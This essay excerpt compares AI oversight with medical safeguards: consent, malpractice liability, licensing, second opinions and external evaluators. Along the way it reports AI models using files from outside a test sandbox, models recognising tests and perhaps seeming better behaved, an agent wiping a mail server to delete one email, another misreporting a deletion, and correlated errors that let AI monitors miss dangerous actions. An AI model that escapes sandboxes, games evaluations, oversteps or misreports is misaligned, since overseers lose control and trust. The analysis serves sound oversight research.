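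In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from a model called Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic was judging its own product, but some of the results were encouraging. One test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger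 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Recognising a test can't help a model seem more capable than it is, but it might help the model seem better behaved. Similarly, a medical student in an exam can't fake knowledge of anatomy, but she can easily be kind for ten minutes to an actor playing a patient.

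Anthropic also looked for this suspicion inside the model. It had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity in test conversations, and a second AI score how far awareness of being in a test had shaped a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43 per cent of the conversations, and three earlier models did so in 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's wording leaves it unclear what the figure means. Anthropic also gave almost no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An approver needs to know this, because a model that remarks that a scenario looks artificial and then acts as it would have anyway is no danger to her.

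Christiano thinks the problem already exists. He told the Toronto audience that AI systems adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), writing for the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

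### Doctors don't share all their patients' values either

One reply is that medicine works well enough without full agreement on values. Shulman thought saving Georgette Malette's life mattered more than her religious objection to receiving blood, and she disagreed. McLellan thought her patients were too ready to choose a caesarean. Informed consent exists largely because doctors and patients disagree about such things.

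But these were disagreements between people who agreed about nearly everything else. Shulman and Malette would both have preferred her to live if she could do so without a transfusion. She could also write her card because she knew that doctors give blood to people who are bleeding. Nobody would think to carry a card forbidding a hospital to shorten its waiting list by letting patients die. Consent deals well with differences the patient can foresee, but an AI's values might differ from an approver's in ways the approver could not foresee.

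A few doctors have lacked even basic human values. A public inquiry found in 2002 that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, had killed 215 of his patients, mostly with injections of diamorphine. Patients who agreed to an injection had no reason to suspect that he meant to kill them, so their consent did not protect them. Doctors like Shipman are extremely rare, so patients can reasonably assume that their own doctor is nothing like him. An approver has much weaker grounds for assuming that an AI has ordinary human values, because the AI did not grow up among people or live in a human body.

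A better reply is that developers can train and test an AI in ways that no hospital could use on a doctor. They can repeat a test with one detail changed, as Wu and colleagues did with the sponsored flights, or look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, and they can retrain the model if they don't like what they find. Shipman's colleagues could do none of this. If these methods become good enough, an approver might have better evidence about an AI's aims than any patient has about her surgeon's.

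According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that better grading will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

Retraining also brings back the problem of choosing whatever looks best. If developers keep adjusting a model until the worrying signs disappear, the model may have lost its bad aims or may have learned not to show them. Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the finished model. But if the model fails and they retrain it until it passes, those tests have become part of the training too.

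## What licences, liability and legal duties add to consent

Patients can't inspect a surgeon's motives either, but they rarely have to depend on them alone. A surgeon who treats a patient carelessly can lose his licence, be sued and damage his reputation, so even a selfish surgeon has reasons to be careful.

### What a surgeon stands to lose

Licensing keeps untrained people out of operating theatres, and a medical board can revoke the licence of a doctor who turns out to be dangerous. Malpractice law deals with individual injuries. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things a patient must show: that the doctor had a duty to treat her, that he breached it by falling below professional standards, that the breach injured her, and that the injury led to losses a court can compensate.

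Suppose a surgeon misreads an X-ray and cuts a nerve during a laminectomy, and the patient is left paralysed. He owed her a duty of care because he had accepted her as a patient. Other surgeons can testify that a competent colleague would have read the X-ray correctly. She must also show that the cut, rather than her original illness, paralysed her, and what losses she has suffered as a result. Her consent doesn't excuse his carelessness, because she accepted only the one per cent risk that remains when a surgeon is careful.

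Most American doctors carry insurance that pays such claims, but a lawsuit still takes up their time, causes them stress and harms their reputation. Patients have sued 31 per cent of American doctors at some point, although more than 70 per cent of those cases ended without a payment.

Doctors also owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone who depends on their judgement. Benthall and Shekman (2023) describe two justifications for it in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. One is that a patient entrusts her body to someone with more knowledge and power than she has. The other is that nobody can write a contract covering everything a surgeon might find, so a general duty has to fill the gaps. They list informed consent among the specific duties that follow from the general ones in healthcare. On that view, consent is one of several things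 a doctor owes a patient and was never meant to protect her by itself.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care

Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and so can soldiers sent to civilian hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to study what happens when patients cannot sue. They compared soldiers treated on and off base, using the families to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers moved to places where they could sue.

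NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports on records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who could not sue, and gave them 22 per cent fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, but did not consider this conclusive.

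So the threat of a lawsuit changes what doctors do, but the extra tests seem to have done patients little good. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The doctors whom soldiers could not sue still had licences, colleagues and commanding officers. The study therefore tested the loss of only one protection, whereas an AI adviser might lack nearly all of them.

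Research on ordinary hospitals points the same way. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed this research and found that most studies showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review mixed small changes in state law with very different measures, such as insurance premiums, and that this mixing may have hidden real effects. It added that doctors often have only a vague idea of the law they work under, and that liability can hardly deter doctors who don't know how serious the threat is.

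Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. They found no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages for pain and suffering. The standard a court applies may therefore affect care more than the amount a doctor stands to pay. This finding is hard to apply to AI agents, because no profession has yet worked out what a careful agent does.

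### How rarely the law reaches a careless doctor

Most patients whom doctors injure through negligence never make a claim. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the records of about 31,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, and 8 of those had filed a claim. After adjusting for sampling, the researchers estimated that about 1.5 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed claims. Most of the claims they found concerned events that the reviewers had not attributed to negligence.

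These figures are more than forty years old, but there is little reason to think claims have become common since. Studdert writes in *Medical Malpractice Law* that the number of paid claims against American doctors fell by 75 per cent over twenty years.

Medical boards could use successful malpractice claims to find dangerous doctors, but often they seem not to. A doctor with one paid claim is about four times as likely to have another, according to Northwestern University's *Physicians with even one paid malpractice claim are far likelier to have* (2023). *Medical Malpractice by the Numbers* (Gottlieb and Doroshow, 2026) quotes a count by the campaign group Public Citizen of 9,837 doctors with at least five malpractice payments since 1990. Boards had never acted against the licences of 75 per cent of them. Gottlieb and Doroshow also work for a campaign group, and the figure doesn't cover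 the people licensing stops from ever practising. Stopping them may be the main benefit of licensing.

### Who answers when an AI agent does harm

Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve a command that looks routine. She approves it, and the command deletes the records of everyone who has booked through her employer's website. The developer that trained the model, the deployer that turned it into a product, or the programmer might be held responsible. Each can blame the others, and the programmer is the easiest to blame because she approved the command.

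An injured party would struggle with each of the four steps of malpractice law. Companies often use their terms to limit what they owe. In its American terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told people not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice, and capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. To show a breach, the injured party would need a standard of care. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that licensing exams, past cases and professional codes define a careful surgeon, while benchmarks for agents only rank them against each other.

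Causation is even harder to establish. Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful output could result from careless testing, from a risk the company knew about and accepted, or from a restriction meant to prevent something worse. Outsiders usually cannot tell which without internal records. The company can also argue that the programmer's approval came between its product and the harm. That argument would fail in medicine, because a patient's consent doesn't cover careless surgery. It should fail here too, unless the prompt stated what the command would do.

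The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took care. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A company cannot use its contract terms to avoid this liability. But the directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury and damage to their property or personal data, so the programmer's employer could not use it to claim for lost bookings.

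A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can ask engineers whether a pacemaker meets that standard, but it might not find an independent expert who could tell whether a superhuman AI's mistaken forecast about mosquitoes came from a defect or bad luck.

A separate European law, the AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits. In July 2026 an amendment postponed that duty until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Europeans will therefore have a new right to compensation for harm from AI about a year before developers have to make such oversight possible.

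American states are relying on older law. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A state can bring such a case when no single user could afford to. But these cases are mainly about what a chatbot told people, so they may settle little about actions that somebody approved.

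### Licensing an AI to practise medicine

Utah is testing whether an AI can take over a small part of a doctor's licensed work. Since January 2026, a system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. State law does not let an AI renew prescriptions, so officials waived that law, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

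Utah's medical licensing board recommended in April that the state suspend the programme, arguing that a renewal requires reassessing the patient. The state answered in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that doctors were still doing so in November.

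TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor would not have renewed in the same way. The sample was small, Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and a disagreement does not show who was right. For now, patients also keep their ordinary protection, because a doctor who could lose their licence signs each renewal. Doctors are due to review the first 250 patients, so the system will be properly tested only after that.

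A model law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go much further. It would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI, in some cases without a human supervising each patient. Versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains, a company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one when its AI did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. A patient who relied on the AI would have the same kind of legal relationship with the provider as she has with a doctor. That would supply the missing duty and standard. But unlike a medical student, the company would get its provisional licence automatically, on its own sworn statement, if the state did not decide within 90 days.

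In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician. But a bill in Congress would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the federal drug regulator approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

A licence restrains its holder only if the holder minds losing it, and a company would mind a great deal. Suspending a faulty model would also stop every copy of it on the same day, which would give regulators a power they lack over doctors. However, a state might be reluctant to suspend a model that thousands of patients had come to depend on.

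### A duty of loyalty for the companies behind AI

Legislators could require AI companies to be loyal to users, rather than license the AI systems themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose such a duty for developers and deployers, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. A company would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence its agent. It could not let the agent steer users towards the company's products in ways that seriously harmed their interests, and it could use their data only to carry out their instructions unless they agreed otherwise. It would also need the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

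Only that last obligation depends on the user's ability to judge a proposal. The rule against steering gives some protection to a shopper who would never have found the cheaper flight, even if she approves whatever she sees.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose these duties without new legislation, because under the law of agency the person giving instructions is supposed to control the agent directly. They also think lawsuits by users would not be enough to enforce the duties. A user cannot see that an agent has steered her, and she usually loses too little to make suing worthwhile, like the shoppers who each overpay by $25. So they want companies to report serious incidents to the federal consumer regulator.

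Benthall and Shekman describe how a company could build a system that meets such duties, but they take no position on which systems the law should cover. The designers would first decide what the system is for and whose interests it serves, then work out what those interests are. If the interests conflict, as those of patients and a hospital can over a waiting list, the designers could borrow from trust law, which lets a trustee favour one beneficiary over another, but not out of self-interest or favouritism.

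Trust law also shows how a duty of care can work when the client doesn't understand the subject. Many American states judge trustees' investments against modern portfolio theory, so a court can ask whether a trustee followed an accepted method even if the client could not have assessed it. This test suits an AI about as good as the best experts. A far better AI might have good reasons to depart from the accepted method. Holding it to the experts' standard would either forbid its best advice or require someone to recognise when an exception was sound.

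### Whether an AI has anything to lose

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot carry such duties themselves. The law assumes that people are self-interested and uses this to keep them loyal. A dishonest broker risks losing income and reputation, and perhaps going to prison. An AI has no money, career or freedom to lose.

The duties also require judgement that current agents often lack. In one case that Cheong and colleagues cite, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory, when they were still in the text it was working from. It apparently did not understand the difference between its memory and that text, so it could not have disclosed it. A duty of complete loyalty could be dangerous, because an agent that put its user above everything else would ignore the developer's safety rules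 whenever the user asked.

More capable agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so that part of the objection may not last. But they still would not have careers or bank accounts. The objection is a good reason not to make software legally responsible, but it does not defeat the Stanford proposal, which puts the duty on companies. Cheong and colleagues also want the law to spread responsibility among the companies that build and run an agent, perhaps with strict liability for some kinds of harm.

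Legal penalties protect people less fully when only the company, and not the AI, has anything to lose. A surgeon still fears ruin when he finds something unexpected in the middle of an operation. A company's fear of a lawsuit affects how it trains and tests its AI months beforehand. That can prevent many mistakes, but in a situation nobody tested, the AI will do whatever its training happens to have produced.

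A threat such as shutdown might give the AI a stake of its own if it is pursuing a goal. But it would then have a reason to hide its mistakes as well as to avoid them, and a very capable AI could be good at hiding them.

### When no one can pay for the harm

Compensation is possible even if the adviser has no motive, as long as someone has the money to pay. Orr (2022), in *Medical injury?*, recommends a scheme like those in Nordic countries, which pay injured patients without making them prove negligence. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, so that the owner of a wiped database would not have to work out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. If contributions rose with each company's record of harm, the fund would also give companies a reason to be careful.

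Even in medicine, the money can run out. Gottlieb and Doroshow cite research showing that when a jury awards more than a doctor's insurance covers, patients collect on average only 15 per cent of the award. For AI, the gap could be much larger. Let p be the chance that an action causes a disaster, H the cost of the disaster, and A everything the company owns. Then:

- expected harm = p × H
- expected payment = p × H or p × A, whichever is smaller

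Suppose a company worth $100 billion lets its AI take an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is $100 million. If it cared only about its own losses, it would spend at most $100 million to remove a risk a hundred times as costly to everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer would want to inspect the company first, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

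Money also cannot make up for some harms. A company could buy food for villagers who had lost their fish, but it could not bring back the species or anyone who had starved. If an AI took control in the way Christiano fears, there might be no court left in which to sue. The threat of having to pay damages later gives a company too little reason to prevent such harms, so the law would have to require evidence of safety before the AI may act. A regulator would then need someone other than the company and its AI who could judge whether that evidence was good.

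## Second opinions and the checking of advisers by others

In medicine, many people can judge an adviser's evidence independently. Even if a patient never takes her scans to a second surgeon, her own surgeon's colleagues may catch a bad recommendation before she has to decide on it, for example by discussing it in a case conference or checking it against published guidelines.

### What a second opinion changes

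Van Such and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care practices had sent to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. They compared the diagnosis in each referral with the clinic's final one. The clinic confirmed only 12 per cent of the original diagnoses, according to Medical Xpress (2017). The clinic refined 66 per cent and completely changed 21 per cent.

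One of the researchers, Naessens, was troubled that referring practices might have completely misdiagnosed more than one patient in five. But doctors often refer patients they cannot diagnose, so the error rate among ordinary patients is probably much lower. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, a study of similar referrals, 147 of the 173 patients arrived with no diagnosis.

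The second doctor can also be wrong, so changing a diagnosis does not always correct it. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* describes three experts who set the reference diagnoses for a large study. Working independently, all three agreed on only 75 per cent of the biopsies. For the rest, switching from one expert to another could by itself have changed the patient's diagnosis.

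Second opinions that patients seek themselves lead to changes less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a later systematic review, cites studies in which the second doctor confirmed 50 to 57 per cent of diagnoses and changed 13 to 15 per cent. Doctors disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. In a lung cancer study from the same review, the second opinion differed on the treatment in 37 per cent of cases and on the diagnosis in 9 per cent. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes a study of 425 patients whose first doctor had recommended an operation. Second opinions supported surgery for 143 of them, and the originally recommended procedure for only 66. Someone in Jerry Canterbury's position might well have heard different advice from another surgeon.

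A patient can't tell from these figures which doctor is right. Disagreement still helps her, because she learns that the decision is less settled than her surgeon made it sound, and she can ask each doctor to respond to the other's reasons.

### Colleagues who stay silent

Hospitals do some of the checking themselves. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* describes the tumour boards at a German cancer centre, where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists discuss a case and compare the proposed treatment with national guidelines. Because a pathologist looks at tissue and a radiologist looks at scans, each may notice something the other could not. Even an outsider can use the guidelines to see that a recommendation is unusual, although there may be a good reason for it.

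Finding doctors who are unfit to practise depends mainly on other doctors reporting them. *Physicians' perceptions, preparedness for reporting, and experiences* (DesRoches and colleagues, 2010) surveyed American doctors in seven specialties. Nearly two thirds completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague (Fierce Healthcare, *Small-practice physicians among most reluctant to report impaired, incompetent colleagues*). But of the 17 per cent who knew of such a colleague where they worked, a third had not reported them (KFF Health News, *Doctors Reluctant To Report Colleagues For Being Impaired, Incompetent*).

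Doctors who kept quiet most often said they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, expected nothing to happen, or feared retribution. A commentator for NEJM Clinician added that incompetence is not always clear-cut, so some doctors may have kept quiet because they were unsure. Hospitals also monitor doctors' performance, which can catch some doctors whose colleagues fail to report them.

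Sometimes all of these checks fail together. Ian Paterson, an English breast surgeon, went to prison in 2017 for wounding patients with operations they did not need. He had treated about 11,000 people and may have harmed more than 1,000, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the independent inquiry report* (2021). He worked in public and private hospitals, among colleagues with the training to see that something was wrong. Lester Aldridge's *Inquiry labels the healthcare system as dysfunctional at almost every level* quotes the inquiry's chair, Graham James, who thought the case "far worse" than the story of one rogue surgeon because the healthcare system had let Paterson's victims down "time and time again".

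A competent checker must also look, be willing to speak up, and get a response. AI checkers have some advantages, since they can examine every case and have no career to protect. But whoever runs them still decides what they look for and who reads their reports.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers let through, so one AI can be a useful check on another. The check is much less useful if the two AIs tend to get the same cases wrong.

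In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that bought both models would have got nearly the same opinion from each.

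More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Raw agreement would have misled them, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions anyway. They therefore measured similarity as

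κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers and scored how much their mistakes overlapped. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and higher scores mean more overlap. More accurate models had higher scores.

They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate. Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge relying on its own knowledge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejects right answers outside that knowledge. As a result, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves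 and underrated stronger ones. A checker less capable than a superhuman adviser could therefore block some of the adviser's best proposals while passing the mistakes they share.

Newer studies have found the same problem in panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six of the most capable models on picking the better of two answers. Errors by models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

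A standard formula shows how much this costs. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For six judges and a correlation of 0.42, that is 1.9. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.4.

### Why the mistakes overlap

AI companies use similar training methods and much of the same public text, and a common error in that text can reach all of their models. Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes when they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size, and Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Developers also train some models on the output of others, which can pass on mistakes.

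Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so most of the trend probably does not have the more innocent explanation that very accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, where everyone fails. Their early results also suggest that giving models different designs may not be enough to make them err differently.

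### What three checkers miss

Suppose that three checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and that any one of them can stop an action. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that some dangers are harder to spot than others, whoever is looking. In a beta-binomial model, each action has its own probability of getting past a checker, and this probability varies between actions according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two checkers' misses is 1/(a + b + 1). An average of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5 require a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The share that all three miss is then

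(0.1/1) × (1.1/2) × (2.1/3) = 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.0385, or 3.85 per cent

The first checker still misses 10 per cent of the actions it should catch. But an action that gets past one checker is probably hard to catch, so the second checker misses it 55 per cent of the time. If the second misses it too, the third misses it 70 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between two checkers' misses | Dangerous actions that all three miss |
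|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.42 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.85% |
| 1 | 10% |

Of 10,000 dangerous actions, 385 would get through at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 10 if the checkers were independent. Even with ten checkers at the same correlation, 1.3 per cent would get past all of them. The 0.42 in the table comes from judging pairs of answers, and the figure for dangerous actions could be higher or lower.

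Doctors' opinions are not fully independent of one another either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so a patient with stable angina who saw a second cardiologist might easily have found that he, too, overestimated the benefit of stents. The difference between doctors and AI is one of degree. Two surgeons have at least trained under different people and seen different patients, whereas an approver who asks the same model again in a new window is consulting an exact copy of her adviser.

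### Finding checkers that fail differently

Buying a second model from another company may help very little, because models from different companies seem to be about as correlated as models from the same company. Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where adding five models that anyone can download to the six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. However, more independent evidence did not always produce the most accurate majority vote, and weaker judges can outvote better ones that are right.

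Letting any single checker stop an action avoids that problem but causes more false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly stop 2 per cent of safe actions, together they stop almost 6 per cent. A company could plant actions it knows are dangerous and choose the checkers that catch what the others miss. It would learn more from this test than from knowing who developed each checker.

Specialised checkers are more promising, because they can fail for different reasons. One AI might compare an action with the user's instructions, while an ordinary program traces where each file came from and another enforces a spending limit. The programs can have bugs, but they are unlikely to misread a sentence in the way a language model does. Specialists on a tumour board likewise each bring different evidence. This arrangement can miss a danger that falls outside every speciality, such as the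 investment fund's AI buying up fertiliser instead of wheat.

Human experts with enough time can also provide a second opinion, and their mistakes will differ from the AI's, though perhaps not entirely. Goel and colleagues cite research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Experts should write down their own view before they read the AI's, or they may adopt its mistake. A government could arrange such a review for a decision about wiping out a mosquito species, but no bank could do so for every payment.

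### Outside evaluators and a waiting period

An outside evaluator checks the AI and the company behind it, much as an inspector checks a hospital without attending each operation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, showed why this is necessary when he admitted of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

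In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started getting access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, though according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

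Access during development matters because some dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company could try to corrupt its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such evaluations itself, but the argument seems right. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

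Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR had disclosed the social ties itself. Published findings can still embarrass a company into changing course, but an evaluator that the company can dismiss is weak protection if the company has something to hide, just as a hospital inspector would be if the hospital could send the inspector home.

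Amodei (2026) has since proposed making outside checks compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines five principles for legislation, including testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that, under the proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test the most advanced models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

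Amodei also suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop later ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, say it would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model. The longer wait would give evaluators a chance to find a hidden fault before the model could pass it on, but only if they are able to detect it.

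David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Sacks's objection is stronger against applying the full rules to every small custom model than against testing the few most capable models, the ones Amodei's proposal covers.

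### When every competent checker is an AI

A licensed tester who cannot follow a superhuman AI's reasoning would have to use other AIs to examine it, and those AIs might share its aims as well as its mistakes. In the GitHub incident that Christiano described, the project's maintainer got a second opinion from an agent that the adviser had set up. At a minimum, someone other than the AI has to choose the checkers and keep the AI from communicating with them.

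Some evidence suggests that a checker can help an AI more capable than itself. Goel and colleagues had small models label training examples for larger ones. The larger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent on a range of language tasks, 4.1 points below the small models, which had specialised in those tasks. After training on the small models' imperfect labels, the larger models gained 7.4 points and surpassed them. The gains were largest where the two had made different mistakes. People, or weaker AIs that people have good reason to trust, might similarly guide an AI they cannot match. But training on correct labels would have added 11.2 points, and the researchers could measure these results only because they already knew the answers.

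Nobody knows the right answer on the mosquito release. Suppose the health official asks five AIs from five companies, and all five recommend it. With a correlation of 0.42, their agreement is worth about two independent opinions. But researchers measured that correlation on questions where people could identify the mistakes, and it might be much higher where they cannot. The official therefore cannot tell whether all five are right or have all overlooked the same thing. If one had objected, she would know that at least one of them was wrong, and she could hold back the release while people investigated.
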